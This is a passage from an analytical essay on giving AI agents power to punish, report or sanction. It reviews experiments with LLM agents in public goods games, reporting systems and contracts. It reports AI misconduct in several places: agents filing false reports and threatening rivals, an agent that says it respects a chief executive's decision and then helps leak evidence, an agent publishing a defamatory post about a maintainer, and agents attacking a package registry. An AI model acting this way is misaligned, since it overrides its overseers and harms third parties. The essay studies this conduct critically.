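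Each agent received another 20 tokens per round. In the community with sanctions, agents could spend these to reward or fine each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on a fine took three from the target. The agents could not talk, and their labels changed every round. The prompts explained the rules but did not give the agents a goal.

| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Choices of the community with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Earnings per round | Implied loss to fines |
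|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 46.8 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 | 41.4 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 | 45.7 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 48.1 | 0.2 |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 | 37.0 | 10.6 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 | 5.2 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 0.22 | 43.7 | 1.9 |
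| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 | 43.5 | 2.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 39.8 | 3.4 |
| People (Gürerk and colleagues) | 18.3 | 92.9% at the end | 1.66 | – | – |

The last column follows from the contributions and earnings. Without fines, agents would earn an average of 40 tokens plus 0.6 for each token contributed. Rewards at 1:1 only move tokens between agents, so any shortfall must come from fines, which destroy four tokens for each one spent.

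People punished more than they rewarded, while every model did the opposite. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues question whether the models understand deterrence. Part of the difference may be that the agents had fewer low contributors to punish, since none of the first four models in the table ever contributed 5 tokens or less. Fines did harm even when agents spent far more on rewards. Llama agents apparently spent about 18 tokens each per round on rewards and only one on fines, yet the fines cost them 4.4 tokens each. The GPT-4o-mini agents lost 7.5 tokens to fines out of the 8.9 that their contributions had gained them. In its single run, o3-mini at high effort earned less than the 40 tokens it would have had if nobody had contributed or punished.

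Rewards could in principle have sustained cooperation in these groups. In a community of seven, contributing a token costs an agent 0.77 tokens, so a full contributor would need about 15 more tokens in rewards than a free rider for contributing to be worthwhile. Llama agents spent enough on rewards to provide that. But GPT-4o-mini agents contributed 15 tokens or more in 83 per cent of decisions while choosing the community without sanctions about 41 per cent of the time, so they must have made some of those large contributions where nobody could reward or fine them.

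The o1 and o3 models, which work through a problem at length before answering, generally cooperated less than the other models. In 69 per cent of its decisions, o1-mini gave 5 tokens or less. Its groups often justified this with game theory, although a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its choices. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning doesn't automatically bring cooperation. The evidence supports this, but it doesn't show that reasoning causes free riding, because all the reasoning models came from OpenAI and differ from the others in more than reasoning. In addition, o3-mini at medium effort always chose sanctions and never gave 5 tokens or less.

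Vallinder and Hughes (2025) also found differences between model families, according to Anagnou and Salge. Twelve copies of a model repeatedly decided how much to give one another. After each game the better-performing half survived, and new agents read the survivors' advice before writing their own strategies. When agents could also spend resources to punish one another, Claude 3.5 Sonnet punished sparingly and scored somewhat higher, while Gemini 1.5 Flash punished too much and lost resources. Results also varied between runs of the same model, so model family was only part of the explanation.

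### When fines lower contributions

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve open-weight models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. The models played the game from the running example for ten rounds. Nine of them could be compared with and without punishment. In four of those nine, the option to punish lowered contributions in the last round, by as much as 53 per cent of the endowment.

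In the median model, agents bought fines in 97 per cent of games, and median spending was 2.5 tokens per agent per round. At a 1:3 ratio, where each token spent takes three from the target, this costs a group 10 tokens per player. Full contributions earn each player only 12 tokens more than no contributions, so even a fully cooperative group would lose most of its gain.

These models differed from people even before punishment was allowed. When nobody can punish, people's contributions usually fall over the rounds, which leaves fines plenty of room to raise them. Eight of the eleven models with complete data still gave more than three-quarters of their tokens in the last round without punishment, so fines had much more room to lower their contributions than to raise them. This helps explain why punishment brought little benefit, though it doesn't explain the harm.

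The models that spent most on fines had the largest drops in contributions (rank correlation −0.84). Bin Tareaf takes this as a sign that the agents respond to punishment in the opposite way to people, but falling contributions may instead have attracted more fines. The two models that never punished, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, don't show which explanation is right. Without the option to punish, they gave all or half of their tokens throughout the game, so they may not respond to what happens in it.

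Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found a smaller effect in the same direction. Teo tested six versions of the model Qwen 2.5, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The option to punish lowered contributions in the last round by 0.3 to 2.3 tokens. Teo contrasts this with a rise of about 12 tokens among people, but that is a demanding benchmark, since average contributions also did not rise in three of the 16 cities studied by Herrmann et al. (Riyadh, Athens and Muscat).

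The outcome may be similar to the one in Athens, but for a different reason. Without punishment, the Qwen agents' contributions stayed level or drifted upwards at every model size. Even when Teo told the largest model that it was playing the final round, it nearly always contributed its usual amount. Fines can do little to improve the behaviour of agents that hardly respond to what happens in the game, and the group still has to pay for the fines.

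### Whom the agents fine

Teo also estimated how much more punishment a player received for each additional token contributed. A positive number in the table means that generous players received more punishment:

| Model size (billion parameters) | All rounds | First round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 1.5 | 0.62 | 1.41 |
| 3 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| 7 | 0.54 | −0.54 |
| 14 | 0.41 | 1.04 |
| 32 | −0.25 | −0.30 |

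Fines deter low contributions only if they fall as contributions rise. In three of the six models they rose instead, which made contributing more expensive than it already was. The largest model's fines fell as contributions rose. Teo calls fines that rise with contributions antisocial, but this measure compares targets with each other, whereas Herrmann et al. compare each target with the punisher. The results also changed considerably when Teo renamed the fines, and Teo treats them as a secondary finding that needs replication.

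In people, revenge explains part of the punishment of cooperators. It can't explain why the models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters punished cooperators in the first round, when nobody had been fined yet. Teo also found almost no correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next (−0.13 to 0.12). This is much weaker evidence against revenge, because punishers were anonymous and the prompt that asked agents whom to punish showed only what the others had contributed in the current round, not earlier fines.

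Agents can turn against punishers when prompted to be vengeful. Anagnou and Salge describe an experiment in which Horiguchi and colleagues (2024) instructed agents to be highly bold and vengeful. In two of ten runs, almost every agent cheated, and agents punished those who had punished cheating. Horiguchi and colleagues think the other agents saw punishing cheaters as disrupting order. The result shows that language-model agents can enforce a harmful norm. It is weaker evidence that they tend to do so, because the prompt asked for vengeance.

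### Rules that agents write and rules that a search finds

*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compared two ways of giving agents rules. Six copies of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, played a public goods game for 40 rounds. Each agent received 10 tokens per round, and contributions grew by half before the group shared them. Agents could also spend one token to fine another agent three. Every ten rounds, the program removed the poorest agent.

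Some groups had no rules. In others, agents proposed rules every ten rounds and adopted them by majority vote, without debate. A third set received fixed rules from an automated search that had tested and revised many versions in advance. The winning version had three rules: contribute all 10 tokens, announce that you will, and spend one token to punish a player who gave less. The score combined wealth and survival, minus spending on fines, and had a practical maximum of about 0.6. Groups with the fixed rules scored 0.47, groups that wrote their own rules 0.38, and groups without rules 0.34.

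Niranjani and colleagues ran 30 deliberations, ten in this game and twenty in a grid world and a trading market. None produced a proposal that agents should pay to punish each other. Niranjani and colleagues infer that self-governing groups are reluctant to sanction their own members. That is hard to reconcile with their finding that 29 of the 30 groups adopted penalties for some authority to impose, such as an automatic deduction from anyone who gave too little. The agents seem to have accepted sanctions but left an authority to impose them, much as participants in *Social Norms, Endogenous Sorting and the Culture of Cooperation* preferred an elected judge to unregulated fines. The simulation had no such authority, so the penalties could work only if agents obeyed voluntarily.

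The search discovered punishment, but punishment may have contributed little to the success of its rules. Average wealth reached about 99 per cent of what it would have been if every agent had contributed everything in every round, so the agents almost never had anyone to fine. They may have contributed because of the threat, or just because the first rule required it. Niranjani and colleagues did not test a version without the punishment rule, which would have separated these explanations.

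Agents without rules seem to have fined each other, although the paper's appendix puts punishment at zero in every public goods game. In one version, the experimenters returned exactly what agents contributed, so contributing did not change a group's total wealth and only fines could reduce it. Groups without rules ended with about 13 per cent less than groups with the fixed rules, and groups that wrote their own rules ended with 2.5 per cent less. Those losses correspond to about 58 tokens spent on fines per game without rules and 11 with the agents' own rules, and the overall scores imply similar amounts. The agents' own rules apparently reduced peer punishment even though they never mentioned it.

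The fixed rules hurt agents in a version of the game where each contributed token returned only 0.75 tokens to the group, so everyone did best by keeping their tokens. Agents with these rules still contributed everything, turning 10 tokens into 7.5 each round. They scored 0.48, below the groups without rules (0.51) and those that wrote their own (0.54). Agents that could revise their rules adapted to the new game.

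### A manager with the power to punish

In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested institutional punishment, giving one agent the power to punish instead of all of them. Five agents played 20 rounds and were told to maximise their own earnings. A manager saw what everyone had contributed and could spend up to 10 tokens on fines and 10 on rewards. Each token spent took three from the target or gave it three. An agent counted as cooperating in any round in which it contributed any amount.

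Grok 3 cooperated in 16 per cent of cases without a manager and in all cases with one. Qwen Plus's cooperation rate rose from 0 to between 56 and 76 per cent, depending on how the group chose its manager. Seyedin and colleagues attribute the increase to enforcement, but the groups with managers could also talk, while the baseline groups could not. Talk alone raised Grok's rate from 4.5 to 95 per cent and Qwen's to 62 per cent. On these figures, having a manager added little to the effect of talk.

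A better test of the manager comes from groups that mixed five different models and could always talk. With an elected manager, all six mixtures cooperated in 99 to 100 per cent of cases. Without one, cooperation fell by between 9 and 19.5 percentage points in each mixture that included Qwen, but hardly changed in the one without it. An elected manager therefore seems to help when a group has several likely free riders. But the manager could reward as well as punish, so fines may not explain the whole effect.

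Discussion also did more than exclusion in an experiment where agents could not fine each other. In *Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026), agents running on small models rated their companions, and poor ratings made it harder to join later groups. The ratings corrected low contributors only slightly, while discussion had several times the effect. Alsobay and colleagues likewise found that communication mattered more than any other feature in experiments with people.

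When the manager's position carried a salary of 5 tokens per round, five of the six models privately offered favours for votes, up from two without the salary. In groups of identical models, the first elected manager won all 27 later elections. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's case for specialised enforcers requires that a community can discipline an enforcer who fails it, but these agents showed little sign of doing so.

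The percentages are rough, because Seyedin and colleagues ran at most five trials per condition and do not estimate how much the trials varied. In two experiments, they tested groups of identical models that could not talk to each other and had no manager. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 96 per cent of cases in one experiment and 55.5 per cent in the other. Many of the differences they report between conditions are smaller than this gap of 40.5 percentage points.

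### How much carries over to other agents

Most of these results come from models that are small or have since been replaced by stronger ones. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues collected their data in early 2025. The tests by Seyedin and colleagues date from June 2026 but used models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 3 and GPT-4o, which were well behind the strongest models by the end of the year.

We can't fill the gap by assuming that behaviour changes steadily with model size. In Bin Tareaf's games without punishment, final contributions in the Qwen3 family fell from the whole endowment in the two smallest models to nothing in the largest. In the older Qwen2.5 family, they rose with size, from 48 to 79 per cent. Teo's largest model fined low contributors, but the second largest did the opposite, so a model one size larger could do either.

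Small changes in wording can matter as much as the rules. Teo described the same sanction as a deduction, a fee, points or a punishment. The 14-billion-parameter model's final contributions ranged from 5.9 tokens with "points" to 10.7 with "punishment". The 7-billion-parameter model gave 15.6 tokens when nobody could punish, 13.6 when the prompt called the sanction a deduction, and 16.0 when it called it a fee, so the option to punish appeared to lower or raise contributions depending on the word used.

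Bin Tareaf found the same fragility in a prisoner's dilemma without punishment. Listing the two possible moves in the opposite order reduced one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Such changes in presentation had a significant effect in only 8 of 71 comparisons. A result from a single prompt may therefore be sound, but only testing other prompts can show whether it is.

Agents may also copy human behavior they have read about. Bin Tareaf tested this with the ultimatum game, in which rejecting a low offer is a form of costly punishment. In an altered version, the responder received 40 points for rejecting, so a player who wanted the most points should have rejected any offer below 40. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which gave it fewer points than rejecting would have. Its boundary was close to the third of the total below which people often reject. Qwen3-8B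 accepted every offer, even one of 10 points. Only one of the twelve models, a small one trained to reason, put its boundary where the payoffs required.

An agent that reproduces human punishment in the familiar game may therefore behave differently when the incentives change. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues tried to make the game harder to recognize in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2026). Their agents share a renewable resource, vote on a common norm and can pay to punish each other, but never see a formula that links their actions to their payoffs. They report that punishment and learning from successful agents can produce cooperation in several language models. Because the agents had both, that finding doesn't show what punishment achieves alone.

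A large number of simulated players can make results look more precise than they are. A hundred copies of one model share a single history, unlike a hundred students in a laboratory. Teo found that copies of a model cluster around a single way of playing, and that a higher randomness setting only spreads them out around it. Repeating a game thirty times measures one model's behaviour under one prompt more exactly, but gives no information about other models. Groups of different models are probably closer to the markets in which agents from different companies will meet. In the experiment by Seyedin and colleagues, Qwen behaved quite differently among other models than among copies of itself.

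Anagnou and Salge question whether a fine matters to such an agent. In these games, the experimenter gives agents a reason to care about tokens, either by telling them to maximise their tokens or by presenting a game they are likely to recognise. A deployed agent may have only a vague instruction to get a good deal and a trained tendency to help whoever it is dealing with. It might change its behaviour a lot after a complaint from another agent but not at all after losing tokens. They also warn that an agent may respond to a sanction by apologising and promising to improve without acting any differently, so experimenters need to measure what it does next.

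## Should AI agents be given the power to enforce norms?

Whether AI agents should be given the power to enforce norms depends on what that power lets them do. An agent that is only allowed to stop dealing with a suspected cheat can do little harm if it is mistaken, but one that is allowed to damage the suspect's accounts or software can do a lot. Much of the research on cooperative AI starts from the more general worry that any ability to enforce an agreement can also be used to coerce.

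### Does coercive power cancel out?

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) defines coercion as an effort to get something from another actor through threats or force, and acknowledges that it often supports cooperation. For example, people can rely on a legal contract because each party has agreed to suffer a penalty for breaking it. But enforcement and extortion use the same skills. An agent that can make credible promises can also make credible threats, and an agent that understands its partners also knows their vulnerabilities.

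Dafoe and colleagues suggest that this may matter less than it seems, because gains in coercive ability tend to cancel out when everyone makes them, while gains in cooperative ability add up. If two chess players both train, for example, neither becomes much more likely to win. They say the argument works best for coercion that only transfers wealth between agents. For coercion that destroys wealth, they rely on deterrence, citing the restraint that leaders with nuclear weapons have shown towards each other.

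Fines in the public goods game destroy wealth. When the ratio is 1:3, each punishment point destroys four tokens. Suppose two players with 32 tokens each assign the other five points. Each loses 20 tokens and ends with 12. Their powers have cancelled out, as in the chess example, because neither has gained on the other, but 40 tokens are gone. If each had taken 15 tokens from the other instead, both would still have 32.

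The argument therefore depends on deterrence, and the experiments on counter-punishment are only partly encouraging, because many people avoided feuds by leaving free riders unpunished. Deterrence discourages justified fines as well as unjustified ones, so the more completely agents' coercive powers cancel each other out, the less those powers can enforce cooperation. Deterrence also fails against an agent that its victims cannot identify or cannot hurt. Dafoe and colleagues limit their optimism to large and widely shared gains in cooperative ability. They do not extend it to a power that only a few agents hold, or that a few use much better than the rest.

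### What would make the power favour cooperators?

The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research in this field, tries to advance abilities that raise social welfare in many settings ahead of abilities that agents can as easily use to deceive or threaten. In the foundation's 2022 seminar *Differential Progress in Cooperative AI*, Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin argued that researchers need to define and measure the difference between these two kinds of abilities, since even skills central to cooperation can do harm.

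The ability to punish peers does not by itself favor cooperators over exploiters, because both can use it equally easily. Suppose the players in the running example can together take 15 tokens from anyone they choose. A free rider earns 3 tokens less than he would by contributing if they fine only free riders, but 27 more if they fine only contributors.

That choice is a matter of propensity, or what an agent tends to do. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* gives punitiveness as an example of a propensity that can promote cooperation or conflict depending on the context. Its companion call for research, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, asks whether particular abilities have a net positive effect on cooperation, in general or in specific settings. The experiments with people favour studying punishment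 in specific settings, because the same rules helped cooperation in Boston but had no effect in Muscat.

Developers could try to train agents to punish only free riders. But Tewolde points out in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the agents on an open platform come from many developers, and whoever runs the platform may have little control over their goals. Small changes in wording have also changed how language models punish. Rules about whom an agent may sanction, and how, apply to every agent on the platform, however it was trained.

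Banning every kind of sanction would also be unsafe. The Cooperative AI Foundation distinguishes cooperativeness from pure altruism, because an agent that cooperates with everyone invites exploitation, and few people would deploy it. A cooperative agent needs some way to respond to exploiters, and the least dangerous one that works is a sensible place to start.

### Contracts and mediation

Agents can sometimes avoid the need for punishment by agreeing beforehand on what each will do and pay. Suppose the four players in the running example sign a contract under which anyone who contributes nothing pays 5 tokens to each of the others. The contract lowers a free rider's earnings from 44 tokens to 29, which is less than the 32 he would earn by contributing. The other three also end with 29. The contract deters him as effectively as a five-point fine does. If he free rides anyway, the group still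 has 116 tokens, whereas the fine would have left it with 96.

A mediator is a trusted third party, such as a program, that acts for anyone who delegates to it, following a plan everyone can read. Here the plan could be to contribute everything if all four players delegate, and nothing otherwise. If the other three delegate, a player earns 32 tokens by joining them and 20 by staying out. The plan has to be this strict because a player who stayed out would earn 44 if the mediator still contributed for the other three. One confused or stubborn agent can therefore stop everyone else from cooperating.

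*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) compared contracts and mediation with two looser arrangements, repeated games and reputation games. In the repeated games, agents kept the same partners and saw what had happened in the last three rounds. In the reputation games, they met new partners each round and saw those partners' recent records. The experiment used six language models and four games, including a prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game, and told each agent to maximise its own points. Under contracts and mediation, each agent proposed a contract or mediator, the agents voted on the proposals, and each then decided whether to accept the winner.

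In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result of simulated selection, in which models that earned more became more common.

| Arrangement | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated games with the same partners | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | – |
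| Reputation, with earlier partners' records too | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, rational players could reach full cooperation under repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller version of reputation, so the gaps in cooperation show how well these models used each arrangement. Tewolde suggests that contracts and mediation are easier to understand, since an agent only has to judge an explicit offer. Stronger models have since surpassed all six and may cope better with reputations. CoopEval did not test fines, so it can't show that contracts work better than punishment.

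The averages also combine very different results for individual models. With contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have scored under full cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.56 and GPT-4o 0.45. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts, although its score is also very uncertain. An arrangement that raises the total can therefore still help shrewd agents more than generous ones. Selection made cooperation nearly complete partly by reducing the share of less successful models, so the last column is not evidence that contracts protect weak agents. Tewolde and colleagues also acknowledge that agents could use contracts to collude against outsiders.

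Contracts need enforcement too. In CoopEval, the experimenters' software recorded what every agent did and adjusted the payoffs automatically. Elsewhere, someone has to establish the facts and collect the payment. If the payment goes to the other members, they have a reason to lie, since each earns 5 tokens if they can make a contributor look like a free rider. Contracts also don't bind agents that decline to sign, so agents may still want some power over non-signers.

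### Five degrees of power

The powers that a platform could grant differ in how much damage a mistake does and in who can put it right:

| Power | What a mistake costs | Likely retaliation | Whose norm applies | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to deal | A lost deal for both sides | Refusal in return | The agent's own user's | The user, who can overrule it |
| Reporting | A wasted check, or a wrongful penalty if nobody checks | False reports in return | The platform's | The platform, if it reviews reports |
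| Marking a reputation | Lost deals with many partners | A bad mark in return | Often each rater's own | Whoever keeps the record |
| Fining through an authorised body | The fine, until an appeal succeeds | Pressure on the body or on witnesses | The body's published rules | The people who run the body |
| Harming directly | Damage that may be permanent | Direct harm in return | The attacker's | Perhaps nobody, if the attacker is anonymous |

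Refusing to deal is the easiest of these to justify. It gives a cooperative agent some protection without letting it take anything from anyone, and two agents that disagree about a norm can stop dealing with each other. In CoopEval's repeated games, the agents' only sanction was to stop cooperating, and that was enough to support considerable cooperation.

The case against letting AI agents refuse to deal with others is strongest when the target has no alternative. If a thousand buyers use copies of one model, and that model misjudges an honest seller, the seller may lose all of them at once. A refusal by the only provider of an essential service can be as coercive as a fine. Communities that respond to every breach by withdrawing cooperation also risk the contagion Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe. Agents should still have this power by default, but those that control something others can't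 get elsewhere should have to give reasons a person can review.

### Reporting and false reports

Reporting leaves the penalty to someone else, and a platform can receive far more reports from its agents than human inspectors could write. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Yaowen Ye and Jacob Steinhardt tested what happens when some of the reporters are dishonest. They built three simulated environments, each with norms adapted from real policies:

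- Marketing agents competed for the votes of simulated social media users and had to avoid deceptive claims.
- Chatbots competed in pairs to give the better answer to a user's request and had to avoid harmful content and privacy violations.
- Fishing agents shared a lake whose stock regrew unless they caught too much, and had to fish sustainably and report honestly.

In each 15-round simulation, half of the agents were meant to be good and half bad. Some of the bad agents ran on a model that Ye and Steinhardt had fine-tuned on bad advice and insecure code, neither of which involved reporting. The others had instructions that ranged from winning at all costs to openly using reports as a weapon.

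At first, the platform removed any agent that was reported, and a removed agent earned nothing more. In the marketing and chatbot environments, the fine-tuned agents filed many false reports, and good agents were removed nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishing environment, the same agents reported mostly accurately. This difference matches their interests, since a marketing agent gains from the removal of any competitor, honest or not, while a fishing agent gains most from the removal of agents that overfish. But when agents in the fishing environment were told to win at all costs, they filed so many false reports that most agents were removed within three rounds.

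Suppose 64 users each cast one vote among 16 equally good marketing agents, so each agent gets an average of 4 votes per round. If a false report removes one of them, the other 15 get about 4.27 each. The gain is small, but an agent loses nothing by filing the report, so it is still worth filing. Bad agents occasionally went further and tried to recruit others to file reports or threatened competitors.

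### How to discount a false reporter

Ye and Steinhardt compared this naive rule with four others. Under "Checked", a small language model examined the evidence before the platform removed anyone. "Backfire" added a penalty, so that a reporter lost its own place if the verifier rejected its report. The remaining two, "RepVote" and "EscRepVote", kept a score for each agent's reliability as a reporter. With v valid reports and f false ones, the basic version is:

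reliability = (2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

A new agent starts with a reliability of 2/3. When agents report a target, the platform adds up their reliabilities and calls the verifier once the sum reaches 2/3. A newcomer can therefore trigger a check alone, but an agent with a bad record needs support from others.

Weighting both kinds of report equally, as RepVote does, lets an agent buy back its credibility by mixing valid reports with false ones. EscRepVote makes each false report count more than the last. An agent with two valid and two false reports fares as follows:

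| How false reports count | Calculation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| The same as valid ones | 4 / (3 + 2 + 2) | 0.57 |
| Three times as much | 4 / (3 + 2 + 6) | 0.36 |
| Three times for the first, six for the second | 4 / (3 + 2 + 9) | 0.29 |

Two such agents acting together could still trigger a check under the first two versions. Under the last, it takes three.

The next table scores each rule by how well it removed violators while sparing agents that complied. Removing agents at random would score 1, and higher scores are better.

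| Rule | Marketing, fine-tuned | Chatbots, fine-tuned | Fishing, fine-tuned | Marketing, told to abuse reports | Chatbots, told to abuse reports | Fishing, told to abuse reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.34 | 1.36 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 3.00 | 6.83 | 2.45 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.63 | 1.62 | 1.56 |
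| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.94 | 1.83 | 2.23 |

Backfire did best against agents explicitly told to abuse reports, because they kept filing false ones and got themselves removed. But it did worse than chance among the fine-tuned chatbots, where it also removed good agents for honest mistakes. In the marketing example, an agent would lose its 4 votes in every later round if its report were rejected, and gain 0.27 if it succeeded. An agent that cared only about votes should then report only if it were about 94 per cent sure that the verifier would agree, so the rule discourages honest agents who are 90 per cent sure as well as liars.

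EscRepVote was first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of environment and bad agent, and never scored below 1.77, so it is the best choice for a platform that doesn't know what kind of bad agents to expect. However, it may suit a short simulation better than a permanent platform. An honest agent that is wrong in one report out of ten still has a reliability of 0.67 after 20 reports, but only 0.36 after 100, because each mistake carries a larger penalty than the one before. A permanent platform would have to let old mistakes expire, or its most active honest reporters would lose their influence.

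These scores measure which agents the platform removed, not whether the threat of removal made any agent behave better. In successful human groups, punishment works mainly through that threat. All the reporting rules also depend on the verifier, and Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that a sophisticated agent might try to deceive it. Still, the experiment is the most direct evidence on asymmetric benefit. With the naive rule, the power to report helped exploiters about as much as cooperators in two of the three environments. With checks and a record of each reporter's mistakes, it mostly helped cooperators.

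### Reports that nobody asked for

The agents in these simulations reported to a platform whose rules they had been given. An agent may also decide on its own to report to an outsider. Jeong, Pham and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Snitches Get Glitches* that agents running on six of ten models sometimes reported their users to someone else without being explicitly told to.

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 worked as an assistant at a fictional version of Anthropic, with instructions to do the right thing even when it was hard. Claude found conflicting safety results for a new model and raised them with the fictional chief executive, who decided to proceed. Claude told him it respected his decision, then tried to alert outside researchers. When that failed, it gave the evidence to a junior employee and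 helped her leak it.

The best argument for letting agents enforce norms is that an agent may be the only witness to serious harm, and the people in charge may be causing it. But Aengus Lynch, who led the research, asked who would be accountable for a leak that nobody had told the agent to make. The scenario was also built to produce a conflict, so it shows what the model could do but gives little evidence of how often it would do so at work.

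Disagreement over norms is another problem. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* warns that if the company trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". One developer's view would then govern reports in every office that used the model. Reporting is therefore safest when the people affected know which breaches an agent may report, and to whom. Reports of serious breaches should go to someone independent of the managers they concern.

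### Marking a reputation

A record of past conduct lets cooperative agents find each other and avoid cheats, and it takes little effort to share. Dafoe and colleagues list reputation systems among the tools that may be more useful for honesty than for deception. The results of CoopEval are a reason for caution. In its reputation games, agents cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history. The researchers gave the agents no shared norm for interpreting the records, which may explain the result.

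Agents can also damage a reputation outside any such system. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the widely used Python plotting library matplotlib, closed a submission from an agent called MJ Rathbun. The project requires a person who understands the code to take part in every contribution. Shambaugh reports in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026) that the agent researched his history and personal information, then published a post that accused him of prejudice and presented invented details as fact. In a second post, the agent listed the lessons it had learned, including to "fight back".

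Nobody has established how far the agent acted alone. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator came forward anonymously and called the project a "social experiment". He said he had not ordered the attack or read the post before it appeared. In a later instalment of The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed it, and a 5 per cent chance that a person wrote the post. The AI Incident Database's *Report 6894* (2026) lists the case under a heading in which the agent "allegedly" published the post.

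If the agent did act alone, its personality file is a plausible reason for its behavior. The file included instructions not to stand down when it was right and not to let "humans or AI bully or intimidate" it, but no instruction to attack anyone. It would take little to turn such an agent into a punisher, and its idea of a violation could be quite different from people's. The agent described the maintainers' rule about human involvement as discrimination. In experiments with people, disputes over the rules themselves made feuds much more likely.

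The case also shows how badly accountability can fail. Writing the post took the agent almost no effort, while Shambaugh had to worry that future employers, or the software they use, would find it. The operator kept the agent running for six days afterwards. The agent apologised but left the post online. News coverage of the dispute then introduced new errors, as 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports.

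One incident doesn't show how common such retaliation is. Matias (2026) was still asking on social media in November whether anyone was collecting examples of AI agents used for harassment. There seems to be no comparable record of deployed agents retaliating against other agents, though few people would be able to notice if they did.

There is a good case for shared records when entries state checkable facts, such as that a seller missed three of its last forty deadlines, but a weak one when agents may publish their opinions of someone's character. A platform that allows entries about others should identify who made each one, let the target reply, and delete the entry after a time.

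### Fines through an authorised body

An authorised body can apply published rules and hear appeals, and disputes that go through it are less likely to become feuds. With AI agents, people can also set the rules and inspect the decisions, even if software handles the routine cases. As with human authorities, the body's errors could be widespread and exploiters could capture it, and agents may be poor at replacing an authority that fails them.

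A wrongful fine also does less harm than a wrongful removal, and the body can pay it back. Removal was the only penalty that Ye and Steinhardt tested. If a contributor in the running example expects to earn 32 tokens a round, wrongful removal after round 3 of 15 costs her 384 tokens, while a wrongful five-point fine costs her 15.

It also matters what happens to the fines. Destroying the money makes the group poorer, and giving it to the accusers rewards false accusations. If the body instead shares a 15-token fine equally among 1,000 members, the group keeps the money and each member receives only 0.015 tokens, too little to motivate a false accusation. Competitors may still accuse a rival falsely to weaken it, so the body would also need to track false accusations.

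On balance, the strongest power worth giving AI agents is to propose fines but not impose them, provided that a named person or organisation is accountable for the result. This process will be too slow or expensive for small disputes, where refusing to deal with the other party is usually enough.

### Direct harm

The best argument for letting agents harm offenders directly is that where there is no authority to enforce norms, an agent that can't harm an exploiter may have no way to deter it. Agents also interact too fast for people to step in. If a known offender would otherwise face no consequences, a credible threat might prevent harm without anyone having to carry it out.

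But the threat works only if victims can tell who attacked them. On 11 May 2026, hundreds of malicious packages appeared on RubyGems, a registry of software for the language Ruby. *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed cyber-attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) attributed them to internal OpenAI agents, which had also tried to steal users' access keys. The attack was not retaliation, but it illustrates how hard it can be to identify an attacker. The researchers published their findings four months later, on 11 September, and had only the packages to work from because they could not see what else the agents did. A victim who struck back within hours would have had to guess who was responsible, and might have hit an innocent party, which would then have had good reason to strike back.

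The power to harm others directly is also the one that the other safeguards limit least. Nobody checks the evidence before an attack, and the attacker uses its own norm to decide who deserves to suffer, however harmful that norm may be. The damage may be impossible to undo, even if the target wants to cooperate again. If an agent faces an exploiter and has no authority to turn to, it can still refuse to deal with the exploiter and warn others. The evidence gives no reason to think direct attacks would protect it better.
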